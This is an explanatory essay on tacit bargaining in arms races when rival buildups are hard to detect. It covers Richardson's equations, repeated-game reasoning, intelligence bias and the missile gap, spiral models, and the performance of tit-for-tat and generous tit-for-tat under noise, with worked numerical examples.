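# Tacit bargaining in arms races when rival buildups are hard to detect

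## Arms races, tacit bargaining and the problem of seeing the rival

Tacit bargaining in an arms race is one state's attempt to limit a rival's forces through its own buildups and restraint, without negotiating a treaty. An arms race is a lasting rivalry in which hostile powers compete to acquire weapons. Both pay for the weapons and neither may end up any safer, so rivals often have something to gain from stopping together. They can sign an agreement, or they can hold back, watch what the other side does, and respond. The second approach depends on observation, which is usually poor. Governments hide their programmes and intelligence services miscount, so a state may punish a rival that kept its side of the bargain or go on trusting one that did not.

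### Bargaining by action

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) described a tacit kind of bargaining in which adversaries watch and interpret each other's conduct, each knowing that the other is watching too. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) defined it as bargaining in which communication is incomplete or impossible. Schelling's examples were drivers jockeying in a traffic jam and neighbours who do not speak to each other. One neighbour might turn the radio off at ten for a week and listen for what happens next door.

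Schelling's military example was poison gas. The armies that fought in Europe in the Second World War did not use the gas they had, under what he considered a largely tacit agreement. He thought the limit held partly because "no gas" was simple. Allowing "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom, which enemies cannot settle without talking. He concluded that tacit agreements need terms that differ in kind from the alternatives. Arms races seldom have such a clear limit. A rival with 420 missiles looks much like a rival with 400, and neither number is an obvious place to stop.

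*Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (Downs and Rocke 1987) gave the definition that later work on arms races builds on. A state bargains tacitly when it tries to change another state's policy through its own behaviour instead of through diplomatic exchanges. Downs and Rocke call this bargaining, and not coercion, because the result depends on voluntary steps by both sides. Few real cases rely on behaviour alone. They cite a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin, under which the United States would have temporarily cut its nuclear forces by half by sending half its submarines to cruise in the Antarctic, mothballing half its bombers and covering half its Minuteman missile silos with 20 metres of earth. Washington would then have invited the Soviet Union to follow within six weeks, and made the cut permanent if it did. The invitation was explicit, but the cut itself was the main means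 of persuasion. The Soviet Union would also have had to be able to see the cut, and confirming where a submarine has gone is much harder than photographing earth over a silo by satellite.

### Richardson's equations

The best-known early model of an arms race has no bargaining in it at all. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and a Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while he served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them in this form, where x and y are the force levels of countries A and B (the quantities of arms they hold) and t is time:

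dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the top line is how fast A's arms grow. The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms, where k is the amount A adds for each unit B holds. The term −ax is what Richardson called fatigue: the more arms A already has, the more the expense holds it back. The constant g is grievance, a push to arm that would remain even if B had nothing. In the bottom line, l, b and h have the same meanings for B. Real policies have sometimes resembled this. Smith points out that before the First World War, Britain aimed to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined.

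Arms levels stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero. If a and b are 2, k and l are 1, and g and h are 10, this happens when each country has 10 units (10 − 20 + 10 = 0), and from any other starting point both countries move toward that level. If k and l are 3 instead, the race never settles, because each country's reaction outweighs its fatigue and both stocks grow exponentially. In general, the race settles if ab is greater than kl and runs away if it is smaller. Richardson suggested that runaway growth could lead to war, and Smith remarks that in principle it could also lead to bankruptcy.

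Fearon (2011) objects in *Arming and Arms Races* that the states in Richardson's equations react automatically, without deciding how much to build or whether to attack. Richardson knew this, and wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equations therefore cannot represent bargaining, in which a state forgoes weapons it could afford in the hope that its rival will forgo some too.

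The countries also observe each other's forces continuously and without error, so the y in A's equation is B's true force level. Researchers who tested the equations on spending data added random terms, but these represent whatever the equations leave unexplained, not what A's government believed.

### What each side wants

A model in which states make choices has to start from what they want. Suppose that each year states A and B each choose either to restrain themselves or to arm. Each state ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) sets out the rankings that matter most here. In the tables, A's number comes first.

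In the prisoner's dilemma each state would most like to arm while the other holds back, but prefers mutual restraint to a mutual buildup.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by arming whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B does not arm and 2 instead of 1 if B does. B reasons the same way, so both arm and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if neither had armed.

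The assurance game differs only in that mutual restraint is each side's best outcome. Oye calls it Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A state with this ranking is a security seeker. It doesn't want an advantage, but it arms if it expects its rival to arm. If the numbers show how much A values each outcome, and not just the order of its preferences, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Below even odds, the risk of holding back alone outweighs the benefit of mutual restraint. Jervis concluded in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that states can end up worse off than necessary even if all of them want to preserve the status quo.

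In Deadlock, both sides prefer a mutual buildup to mutual restraint, so they have nothing to bargain over. The same is true if only one side has this preference.

| Deadlock | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

An aggressive state is one that prefers to arm regardless of what its rival does. In a single year, this describes states in both the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock, but a state in the prisoner's dilemma would still gain from an enforceable bargain.

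All of these rankings can produce an arms race. According to Downs and Rocke, the only formal requirement is that each side prefer a mutual buildup to cutting its forces alone. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson 1985) therefore leaves out the game of Chicken, where a mutual buildup is the worst outcome for both sides. The rivals' rankings can also differ. A security seeker may face an aggressive state, and from outside their race looks like any other, with both countries building year after year. Oye cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that anyone who observes a conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why cooperation failed. A government inside the race can do harm by misjudging its rival either way, since the restraint that would calm a security seeker gives an aggressive state a lead.

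### Repetition and the discount factor

States set their military budgets every year, so a rival that cheats this year faces a response next year. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, B holds back until it sees A arm, and then arms every year after that. If A also holds back, it gets 3 every year. If A cheats, it gets 4 this year and 2 in every later year, so it gains 1 now and loses 1 in each year that follows.

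Whether the gain is worth the later losses depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures what a payoff next year is worth today. The later losses add up to δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds the gain of 1 when δ is above one half. So A restrains itself, without a treaty or court, as long as it values a payoff next year at more than half of the same payoff this year.

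A government may have a low discount factor because it is impatient, as a political leader in a final term might be (Oye's example), or because the rivalry may end or change its nature. A government that values next year at 0.95 of this one, and sees a one-in-ten chance that the rivalry will have ended or changed by then, has a discount factor of about 0.86. In theory, restraint would fail entirely if both sides knew which year would be the last. Neither would hold back in that year, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the year before, and so on back to the first year. Oye does not think this matters much among states, because they generally do not know when the last round will come.

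A more serious objection is that weapons accumulate. Each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma starts from the same position, but in a real arms race this year's missiles are still there next year, and somebody may use them. Fearon's model includes both features. Each period, two states decide whether to add a unit of arms and then whether to attack, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender. If the states are patient and conquest is worthwhile, both build until neither could reach that ratio by adding one more unit while the other added none. They stop at one unit each when m is 3, two when m is 2, and eleven when m is 1.1. They are guarding against breakout, a buildup meant to win a decisive advantage before the rival can respond. The more arms a state can add unseen, the more both must hold before they can safely stop. On this account, poor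 visibility leads to larger arsenals even when neither state cheats or makes a mistake.

### The estimate and its errors

Both arguments for restraint rest on B noticing what A does. Oye makes this a condition of any strategy of answering like with like: a state must be able to tell cooperation from cheating reliably. What it has to go on is an estimate, which has three parts:

estimate = true force level + bias + noise

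Noise is random error, as likely to make an estimate too high as too low. Bias is error consistently in one direction, usually towards overstating the rival's forces. A government can reduce noise by averaging several independent counts, because the random errors partly cancel, but averaging doesn't reduce bias, which is the same in every count.

Suppose B has 100 missiles, and A's analysts overstate by 10 on average, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 15. If A concludes that B has built up whenever the estimate exceeds 120, it will raise a false alarm in about one year in four when B has done nothing. If B does go to 130, A will miss the buildup about one year in eleven. Moving the line to 135 cuts false alarms to about one year in twenty but raises missed buildups to more than one in three. With the same intelligence, A can reduce one kind of error only by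 accepting more of the other. If the analysts did not overstate and the line stayed at 120, A would raise a false alarm about one year in eleven and miss a buildup to 130 about one year in four. A government whose analysts lean towards the worst case therefore misses fewer buildups but raises more false alarms, possibly without knowing it.

Cheating is more tempting when the rival may not detect it. If B notices A's cheating each year only with probability q, the minimum discount factor needed to keep A honest in the example above rises from one half to 1/(1 + q), which is two thirds when B has an even chance of noticing and 0.8 when it has one chance in four. False alarms can end restraint even when neither state cheats. If each of two honest states runs a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm every year, and each would respond to one by arming permanently, the chance that their restraint lasts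 ten years is about 36 per cent.

Bias raises arms levels even among states that react as mechanically as those in Richardson's model. If A always overestimates B's arms by 3 units, its reaction term grows by 3k, as if its grievance had grown by that much. If both countries make this error in the first numerical example, each comes to rest at 13 units instead of 10. When Downs and Rocke chose a level of bias for their computer simulation of an arms race, they judged that a higher level would make tacit bargaining almost impossible and that a lower one would be naive in light of history.

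### Three kinds of ignorance

A state may be uncertain about more than the size of its rival's buildup. Downs and colleagues list imperfect intelligence alongside deliberate misrepresentation, problems of interpretation and problems of control. By problems of control they mean that a government may not fully command its own forces or programmes. Oye observes that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when cancelling it would respond to a rival's move. A rival that keeps building may therefore have decided to cheat or failed to stop its own shipyards.

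In modeling arms races, it helps to distinguish ignorance of a rival's aims, of its actions, and of what it has seen. A state could count every missile on the other side and still not know the rival's aims, because a security seeker that expects the worst builds just as an aggressive state does. It could also be sure that the rival is a security seeker but have little idea how many missiles it has. Better satellites help with counting missiles but do not resolve the uncertainty about aims.

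A government may also not know what its rival has seen, and this problem is easier to overlook. For example, B has 100 missiles and has added none, but A estimates that B has 130 and builds 30 in reply. B knows it has added none but doesn't know about A's estimate, so it sees an unprovoked buildup. If B responds by building more, A will take this as proof that its first estimate was right. Each government is acting sensibly given what it knows. Comparing estimates could clear up the mistake, but each government would have to reveal how well it can see its rival's forces, and the rival would have to believe what it was told.

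In each round of a tacit bargain, a state estimates the rival's force level and infers from that estimate what the rival has done and what it wants. The state then chooses a reply, which may be to do nothing, and the rival interprets that reply, subject to its own errors.

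## From an estimate of forces to a judgment of intentions

A government can go wrong at several points between counting a rival's weapons and deciding what they are for. Downs and colleagues list four sources of uncertainty. Two of them, misrepresentation and imperfect intelligence, distort the estimate. The other two, problems of interpretation and control, can mislead a government even when its estimate is accurate.

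Imperfect intelligence mostly adds noise to an estimate of a rival's forces. Cloud hides a missile site one month and not the next, or an informant sees only one factory out of five. Misrepresentation adds bias, because the rival pushes the estimate in whichever direction suits it. A state planning a breakout wants to look weaker than it is, while a weak state that fears attack may want to look stronger. An analyst who knows that the rival is lying still has to work out whether it is overstating or understating its strength.

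A country that has the facts about its rival must still interpret them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, point out that a country can rarely tell whether its rival sees the country's military spending as normal or as a provocation, or whether the rival blames a border skirmish on a hot-headed lieutenant or on a change of policy. The lieutenant's attack is also a problem of control, because the other side correctly observed an attack that his government never chose.

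### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials and politicians feared a missile gap, a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). In a *National Intelligence Estimate* since published by the State Department, American agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. But according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the Soviet Union had put only four R-7 missiles in place at Plesetsk, north of Moscow, by mid-1960, and it never deployed any more of that type.

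Air Force intelligence expected a number near the top of the range, and every member of the United States Intelligence Board thought more than 200 was unlikely. The agencies disagreed by 60 missiles, but even their lowest figure was more than 130 too high. Anyone who judged the uncertainty by how much the analysts disagreed would have badly underestimated it, because the analysts shared the same wrong assumptions.

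The agencies also miscounted missiles they believed were already in service, although counting is easier than forecasting. At the start of September 1961, according to Weapons and Warfare, President Kennedy learned that earlier estimates of 50 to 100 operational missiles were probably too high. A new estimate that month put the number at 10 to 25, which was still too high.

Soviet secrecy partly explains the American error. A document in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* admits that the agency did not know how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had, and says the Soviets did everything in their power to withhold the data. But British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence and estimated ICBM numbers more accurately, apparently because they started from different assumptions, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles. The American error was therefore partly one of interpretation.

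There was also some confusion about what to count. The CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975) credits two estimates from late 1959 as the first to treat the number of launchers as more important than the total number of missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, belief in the gap came mostly from comparing unlike numbers, including projections of how many missiles the Soviet Union could deploy in future. During the years of the supposed gap, the United States always had at least as many ICBMs deployed as the Soviet Union. In another *National Intelligence Estimate*, the analysts had called their figures for future years "highly tentative" and offered none beyond 1963. A CIA talking paper later maintained that the estimates had contributed to the missile gap crisis without causing it, though the agency had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

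Later in the 1960s, American forecasts of Soviet forces erred in the other direction. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared forecasts from that decade with what the Soviet Union went on to deploy, and found that most were too low. If Washington had drawn the natural lesson from the missile gap and lowered every estimate, it would have made these later errors worse. A government can correct for bias only if it knows the direction and rough size of its current bias, but it usually has evidence only about its bias several years ago.

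### What one report proves

Suppose state A receives a report that state B is building up its forces. A can use Bayes' rule to judge whether B is aggressive or a security seeker, but it needs three numbers. The first is the prior, the probability A gave to B being aggressive before the report. The other two are how often an aggressive state appears to build up and how often a security seeker does, whether because the state really built up or because analysts made a mistake.

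Suppose A's prior probability that B is aggressive is 20 per cent, and that aggressive states appear to build up 80 per cent of the time and security seekers 30 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such rivals, 20 are aggressive, and 16 of those appear to build up. The other 80 are security seekers, and 24 of those appear to build up. So 16 of the 40 rivals that appear to build up are aggressive, and A's revised probability, called the posterior, should be 40 per cent. If security seekers appear to build up only 5 per cent of the time, just 4 of the 80 do, and the posterior is 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent.

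The difference is large enough to reverse A's policy. In the assurance game with the payoffs given earlier, a security seeker should hold back as long as it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If A expects other security seekers to hold back, it should hold back when the posterior is 40 per cent and arm when it is 80 per cent. The same report can therefore justify either policy, depending on how often a harmless rival would have produced it. A is less likely to have this number than any other it needs, because estimating it requires a record of old estimates and the true figures to check them against.

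Now suppose that A's analysts overstate B's forces and A doesn't know it. Security seekers appear to build up 30 per cent of the time, but A believes the figure is 5 per cent. One report of a buildup makes A 80 per cent sure that B is aggressive, when it should be only 40 per cent sure. After a second report, A is over 98 per cent sure, when two independent reports would justify only 64 per cent. The two reports probably aren't independent if the same analysts made the same mistake twice, in which case even 64 per cent is too high.

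More evidence will not necessarily correct this. With A's mistaken numbers, each alarm multiplies the odds that B is aggressive by 16 (0.8 divided by 0.05), and each quiet year divides them by 4.75 (0.95 divided by 0.2), so it takes nearly two quiet years to cancel one alarm. If a harmless B sets off alarms in fewer than about 36 per cent of years, A will eventually conclude that B is a security seeker, though more slowly than it should. If the bias pushes alarms above that rate, A will become surer over the decades that B is aggressive, even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

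### When a buildup should raise fear

Psychological bias is a common explanation for why rivals grow more suspicious of each other as they arm. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, asked whether states without such bias would also grow more suspicious. In Kydd's model, each of two states is either a security seeker or greedy, which corresponds to an aggressive state here. Each also receives private intelligence about the other, which is usually right and leaves it either trusting or fearful. Because this intelligence can be wrong and neither state knows what the other has heard, each is unsure whether its rival is greedy and whether its rival thinks *it* is greedy.

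In the first round, the states choose whether to build weapons, and may attack. In the second, they can attack but not build, since there would be no later war in which to use new weapons. The model gives an advantage to striking first because two security seekers would otherwise have no reason to go to war.

In the equilibrium that produces a spiral, trusting security seekers hold back, while fearful ones build as greedy states do. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of states are greedy and 40 per cent of security seekers are fearful. Of every 100 states, 20 greedy ones and 32 fearful security seekers then build, so seeing a state build raises the chance that it is greedy from 20 to 38 per cent. A buildup would prove greed if no security seekers were fearful, and would reveal nothing if all of them were, because every state would build. A buildup should therefore rationally raise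 fear whenever some security seekers would have held back, but by less the more of them are fearful. A government that is sure its own peaceful intentions are obvious will tend to overlook fear as a motive, and so overestimate the chance that a state building arms is greedy.

Kydd also finds that beliefs can polarise. With the numbers above, a buildup multiplies the odds of greed by 2.5 for everyone who sees it. An observer who put the probability of greed at 10 per cent raises it to 22, and one who put it at 30 raises it to 52. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but their estimates are now 30 points apart instead of 20.

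Restraint has the opposite effect. In the spiral equilibrium only a trusting security seeker fails to build, so its rival can recognise it at once. In another equilibrium fearful security seekers can hold back too. Kydd concludes that this is especially likely for weak states and for states that an arms race or a war would hurt badly. The signal has to carry some risk, because a greedy state would happily imitate a concession with no military value. But a concession with too much military value is too dangerous for a security seeker to make. Kydd gives the example of the German kaiser, who told a *Daily Telegraph* reporter that Germany was building its navy against Japan. He gave up nothing by saying so, and relations with Britain got worse.

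In Kydd's model, a security seeker holds back because it wants its rival to know that it is a security seeker, and two rounds are enough for that. Its restraint does not depend on fear of later punishment, as it would in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

#### Other things to be unsure about

In *Arms Races and Arms Control*, Kydd (2000) uses a different model, which he associates with hawks. In this model, the two states have a real conflict of interest, and it is uncertain whether at least one of them can bear the strain of higher military spending. A buildup is evidence more about the rival's ability to sustain that spending than about its aims. Kydd finds support in the model for the common complaint that arms control is hardest to achieve when it is most needed.

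The two models have conflicting implications for whether a government should hold back. If the rival is unsure of the government's aims, restraint may reassure it. If the rival is unsure how long the government can keep paying, restraint may look like exhaustion and encourage the rival to spend more.

A third possible doubt is whether military technology favours attack, which would put two rival states in a prisoner's dilemma, or defence, which would put them in an assurance game. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) consider two states that each get a slightly inaccurate reading of this balance. A state whose reading clearly favours attack will arm. A state whose reading is slightly more favourable to defence knows there is about an even chance that its rival's reading is less favourable than its own, in which case the rival will arm. If it would lose more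 by holding back alone than it would gain by matching the rival's restraint, it arms too. The same reasoning then applies to a state with a slightly more favourable reading, and can be repeated for any reading. No state ever holds back, however small the errors are, even when both are certain that defence has the advantage.

Talking beforehand often fails to help in this model, although it can help in Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race game. The result depends on governments reasoning about each other's reasoning to any depth, which no real government does. Acharya and Ramsay acknowledge this and treat the endless chain of reasoning as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how their rivals see them. The model still shows that a doubt can do damage even when neither state suspects the other's motives.

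### Errors that only one side can see

The models so far end after one or two rounds. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also start with a single round, but they then repeat it and track who knows about each mistake. In their model, an aggressive state always arms. A security seeker's payoffs are as follows, where l > 0 is its loss from holding back alone and g < 1 is its payoff from arming against a rival that holds back.

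| Payoff to a security seeker | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 1 | −l |
| It arms | g | 0 |

Let μ be the probability that the rival is aggressive, and suppose that both sides choose at the same time. If a security seeker expects other security seekers to hold back, it gets (1 − μ) − μl by doing so and (1 − μ)g by arming. It should therefore hold back if

μ ≤ 1 / (1 + l/(1 − g)).

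With l = 1 and g = ½, the limit is one third, and each state's estimate of the chance that the other is aggressive has to be below it. If everyone knows that A is harmless but A thinks B is probably aggressive, A will arm, and B, knowing this, will arm too.

Next, let A move first and B respond to what it sees. B mistakes restraint for arming with probability π, and never makes the opposite mistake. If B arms whenever it believes that A has armed, A should hold back as long as

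μ ≤ 1 / (1 + l/(1 − π(1 + l))).

When π is 5 per cent, the limit rises from 33 to 47 per cent. A can be more suspicious and still not arm, since B will see any arming and arm in return, so A no longer gains anything by it. This advantage of taking turns disappears if errors are too common (in the example, if π is above 25 per cent).

An observer who knows its alarms are often false has good reason to ignore them, so reducing errors can at first make an unjustified reply more likely. Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit Fearon with the point that middling intelligence can be worse than either good or bad intelligence.

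#### Spirals and traps

In the repeated version, the two states take turns moving first. Their types never change, errors in different periods are independent, and each state considers only its payoff in the current period. A conflict spiral is a long stretch of conflict that results from one mistake. How it ends depends on what the states know about the mistake.

If both sides can see the mistaken reports, two security seekers eventually reach peace with certainty. Suppose B receives several reports that wrongly show A arming, and begins to arm in response. A knows about the reports, so it does not become more suspicious of B and keeps holding back until B receives a correct one. A single correct report is enough to show B that A is a security seeker, because an aggressive state never holds back.

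Usually, though, A will not know what B thinks it saw. In one example, B starts with a suspicion of 20 per cent and has an error rate of 5 per cent. In the first period A holds back, but B thinks A has armed. B's suspicion rises to 83 per cent, since 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.83. B then arms when its turn comes to move first.

A now sees B arming. B may be aggressive, B may have misread A in the first period, or A may be misreading B now. The chance of at least one error in two periods is 9.75 per cent, so A's suspicion rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0975), or 72 per cent. That is well above the limit of 47 per cent, so A arms in the third period. B learns nothing from seeing this, because by now a security seeker would arm too. B arms again, and neither state ever has a reason to stop. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this permanent spiral a conflict trap. It required both the first mistake and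 A's ignorance of it, since A would have excused B's response had it known.

They suggest that international organisations may do some of their most useful work by helping governments recognise each other's misperceptions. The model leaves out what a government reveals about its intelligence when it discloses an estimate.

#### Forgetting and conflict cycles

The last version adds forgetting. Each state knows only the rival's latest apparent move, like new leaders who inherit a quarrel without knowing how it began. One mistake still starts a spiral, but the spiral ends. As the periods pass, it becomes more likely that an accident has occurred at some point, so being in conflict becomes weaker evidence that the rival is aggressive. With the numbers above, suspicion falls to 45 per cent after seven periods, just below the limit. The next state to move then holds back regardless of what it has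 seen, and peace returns until another mistake restarts this conflict cycle.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky illustrate their model with the civil wars between Liberals and Conservatives in Colombia, which broke out in 1851, 1854, 1859 and several times afterwards. The pattern is similar to the model's, but many other things could make civil wars start and stop, and the example doesn't test the model.

### How often security seekers fight by mistake

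Kydd later wrote, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), that tragic spirals between security seekers are "likely to be a small proportion of observed conflicts", especially as information improves. Two security seekers come into conflict only if one makes a mistake, whereas an aggressive state causes conflict every time. As better information makes mistakes rarer, a larger share of conflicts involves an aggressive state.

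Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept this for a single encounter but not for a rivalry that goes on indefinitely between states with short memories. The table applies their formulas to both cases, with the same payoffs and 20 per cent prior as before. Conflict here means that at least one side arms.

| Chance of mistaking restraint for arming | Share of conflicts between two security seekers: single encounter | Share of conflicts between two security seekers: repeated, with forgetting | Periods between fresh starts |
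|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 24% | 7 |
| 1% | 2% | 20% | 30 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 19% | 289 |

When intelligence is nearly always right, the tragic share falls almost to nothing in a single encounter, as Kydd expected, but it hardly changes in the repeated game. Spirals start less often, but they last longer, because a state that has little reason to doubt an alarm takes much longer to consider that the conflict might have been an accident. These two effects nearly cancel out.

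Even when states interact repeatedly, tragic conflict stays common only if they forget past events and cannot see each other's mistakes. If they remember everything, only a mistake in the first period can trap them permanently. Had B seen A correctly then, it would have known for good that A was a security seeker, and could have attributed any later hostility to error. The chance of a trap is therefore roughly the error rate, and it shrinks as intelligence improves, just as in the single encounter.

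Assuming that states remember only one period is extreme, because governments keep archives. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that beliefs would also fail to settle if states remembered everything but their types changed over time. In a long rivalry, changing types seem more realistic than fixed ones, because governments change hands and a record of restraint under one leader is weaker evidence about the next.

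The model also assumes that states care only about the current period, which rules out restraint as an experiment, where a government holds back once during a conflict to see what happens. A patient government might find that worthwhile and escape a trap that catches the states in the model. The assumption of independent errors, by contrast, makes peace easier to restore. In the version with visible mistakes, peace returns because B eventually sees A correctly, but if B's analysts make the same mistake every year, that may never happen. The model also leaves out missed buildups and accumulating arsenals, so forgiving a rival is less dangerous in it than in a real arms race, where the rival may be preparing a breakout.

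Reducing initial suspicion can also reduce conflict, sometimes by more than better intelligence does. With forgetting and an error rate of 1 per cent, two security seekers spend about 14 per cent of the time in conflict if each starts with a 20 per cent suspicion of the other. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 per cent lowers this only to 13 per cent, while cutting the initial suspicion to 5 per cent, with the error rate still at 1 per cent, lowers it to about 3 per cent.

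## Exact matching and proportional replies under noise

A government that cannot tell whether its rival is aggressive still has to decide what to build next year. The simplest rule is exact matching, better known as tit-for-tat, in which the government holds back at first and then does whatever its rival appeared to do the year before. The rule became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in 1980. Contestants submitted programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, and tit-for-tat won both times. It won the second tournament even though, as Crescenzi, Best and Kwon note in *Reciprocity in International Studies* (2010), entrants had a report explaining why it had done well in the first.

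Tit-for-tat is much milder than the permanent retaliation that made restraint worthwhile in the earlier example of a repeated game. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, recalls that permanent retaliation came 52nd out of 62 entries in his second tournament, and last among the 39 that never cheated first. It gives a rival the strongest possible reason to show restraint, but a single mistake sets it off for good. Tit-for-tat returns to restraint as soon as the rival appears to. Even so, it is poor protection against errors, which the programs in Axelrod's two tournaments never made.

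### How one mistake echoes

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat, and one year B wrongly concludes that A has armed. The next year B arms while A holds back. The year after that, A arms in reply, while B stops arming because it saw A hold back. B then responds to A's buildup, and they keep alternating, each convinced that it is only retaliating. Crescenzi and colleagues cite Axelrod and Robert Keohane's view that Soviet-American détente collapsed partly for a similar reason, with each side concluding that the other was taking advantage of its restraint.

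An illustrative calculation shows how much damage this does. Let ε be the probability that a state misreads its rival in any one year, whichever way the error goes, and let the two states' errors be independent. The table gives the probability of moving from each situation in one year to each situation in the next.

| This year | Next year: both restrain | Only A arms | Only B arms | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
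| Both restrain | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | ε² |
| Only A arms | ε(1 − ε) | ε² | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) |
| Only B arms | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² | ε² | ε(1 − ε) |
| Both arm | ε² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² |

Each column adds up to 1, so if all four situations are equally likely this year, they are equally likely next year too. From any starting point, the probabilities move towards that even split. Each state then restrains itself half the time, and both do so in the same year a quarter of the time. With the payoffs given earlier, each gets 2.5 a year on average, halfway between the payoffs for mutual restraint (3) and a mutual buildup (2).

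The result is the same whether ε is 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Fewer errors mean fewer quarrels, but each quarrel lasts longer because only another error can end it. The same offset kept tragic conflicts common in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model with forgetting. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat performs drastically worse even at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

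But it may take decades to approach the long-run result. Starting from mutual restraint, the chance that a state is restraining itself after t years is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^t. If ε is 5 per cent, that chance is 67 per cent after ten years and 54 per cent after 25. If ε is 1 per cent, it is still 91 per cent after ten years, and the first error occurs after about 50 years on average. These figures treat one round as a year. Axelrod suggests that a round in an arms race lasts as long as a state needs to observe a change and respond, which might be one annual budget cycle. Two rivals with fast budgeting and excellent intelligence could therefore go through more rounds, and make more errors, in the same period than two slower ones.

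### Errors in one direction

The even split depends on false alarms being as likely as missed buildups. Let f be the chance of a false alarm when the rival has held back, and m the chance of missing a buildup when it has armed. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players hold back m/(f + m) of the time. For the biased analysts in the earlier missile example, f was about one in four and m about one in eleven. Two tit-for-tat players with such analysts would each hold back only 27 per cent of the time. Without the bias, the two error rates swap and restraint rises to 73 per cent. If states raise false alarms but never miss a buildup, restraint eventually disappears.

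So missed buildups help tit-for-tat, because a state does not answer a retaliation it overlooks. Jonathan Bendor argued in a 1993 article that noise can help some strategies, and the table above shows a simple case. Two states that start out arming and copy each other perfectly will arm forever, but with errors they restrain themselves half the time. This benefit matters little to a government whose rival is aggressive, since the buildup it misses may be the start of a breakout.

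In *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Signorino (1996) simulated one-directional errors and found that errors towards hostility trap quick-to-retaliate rules in alternating reprisals or permanent conflict, though generosity and contrition can reduce this effect. Errors towards cooperation can get forgiving rules out of such conflicts but leave them open to exploitation.

### Forgiveness and its limit

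The obvious repair is to let some apparent cheating go unpunished. In generous tit-for-tat, a state that sees its rival arm still holds back with probability g. If the rival in fact restrained itself, the state restrains itself with probability 1 − ε + εg. If the rival armed, the probability is ε + (1 − ε)g. When both states follow the rule, the long-run rate of restraint is

[ε + (1 − ε)g] / [2ε + (1 − 2ε)g].

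With ε at 5 per cent, this illustrative rate is 50 per cent when g is 0, 76 per cent when g is 0.1, and 92 per cent when g is one third. With any forgiveness, unlike under strict tit-for-tat, the rate approaches 100 per cent as errors become rarer. Forgiveness also works when all errors are false alarms. If these occur 5 per cent of the time, raising g from 0 to one third increases restraint from 0 to 91 per cent.

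Molander concluded that some unconditional generosity repairs tit-for-tat without exposing a player to exploitation. With too much generosity, though, a rival may cheat on purpose because it knows it will often escape retaliation. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, arming always raises a state's payoff by 1 in the current year, and its rival's arming always lowers it by 2. If there are no errors, arming raises the chance of retaliation next year by 1 − g, where g is the chance of being forgiven. Cheating therefore brings the rival no net gain as long as 2δ(1 − g) is greater than 1, where δ is the rival's discount factor. With δ at 0.86, g has to stay below 0.42.

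Errors lower that limit. A state that misreads its rival sometimes punishes restraint and sometimes overlooks arming, so arming raises the chance of retaliation by only (1 − 2ε)(1 − g). The next table shows the effect when δ is 0.86. Its last column assumes that both states set g just under the limit.

| Chance of misreading the rival | Highest safe forgiveness | Long-run rate of restraint |
|---|---|---|
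| 1% | 0.41 | 99% |
| 5% | 0.35 | 92% |
| 10% | 0.27 | 83% |
| 20% | 0.03 | 54% |

States that misread their rivals' buildups more often have more need to forgive, but they can forgive less without inviting cheating. In this example, even strict tit-for-tat fails to deter cheating when the error rate exceeds about 21 per cent, because the rival's payoff then depends too little on its own actions.

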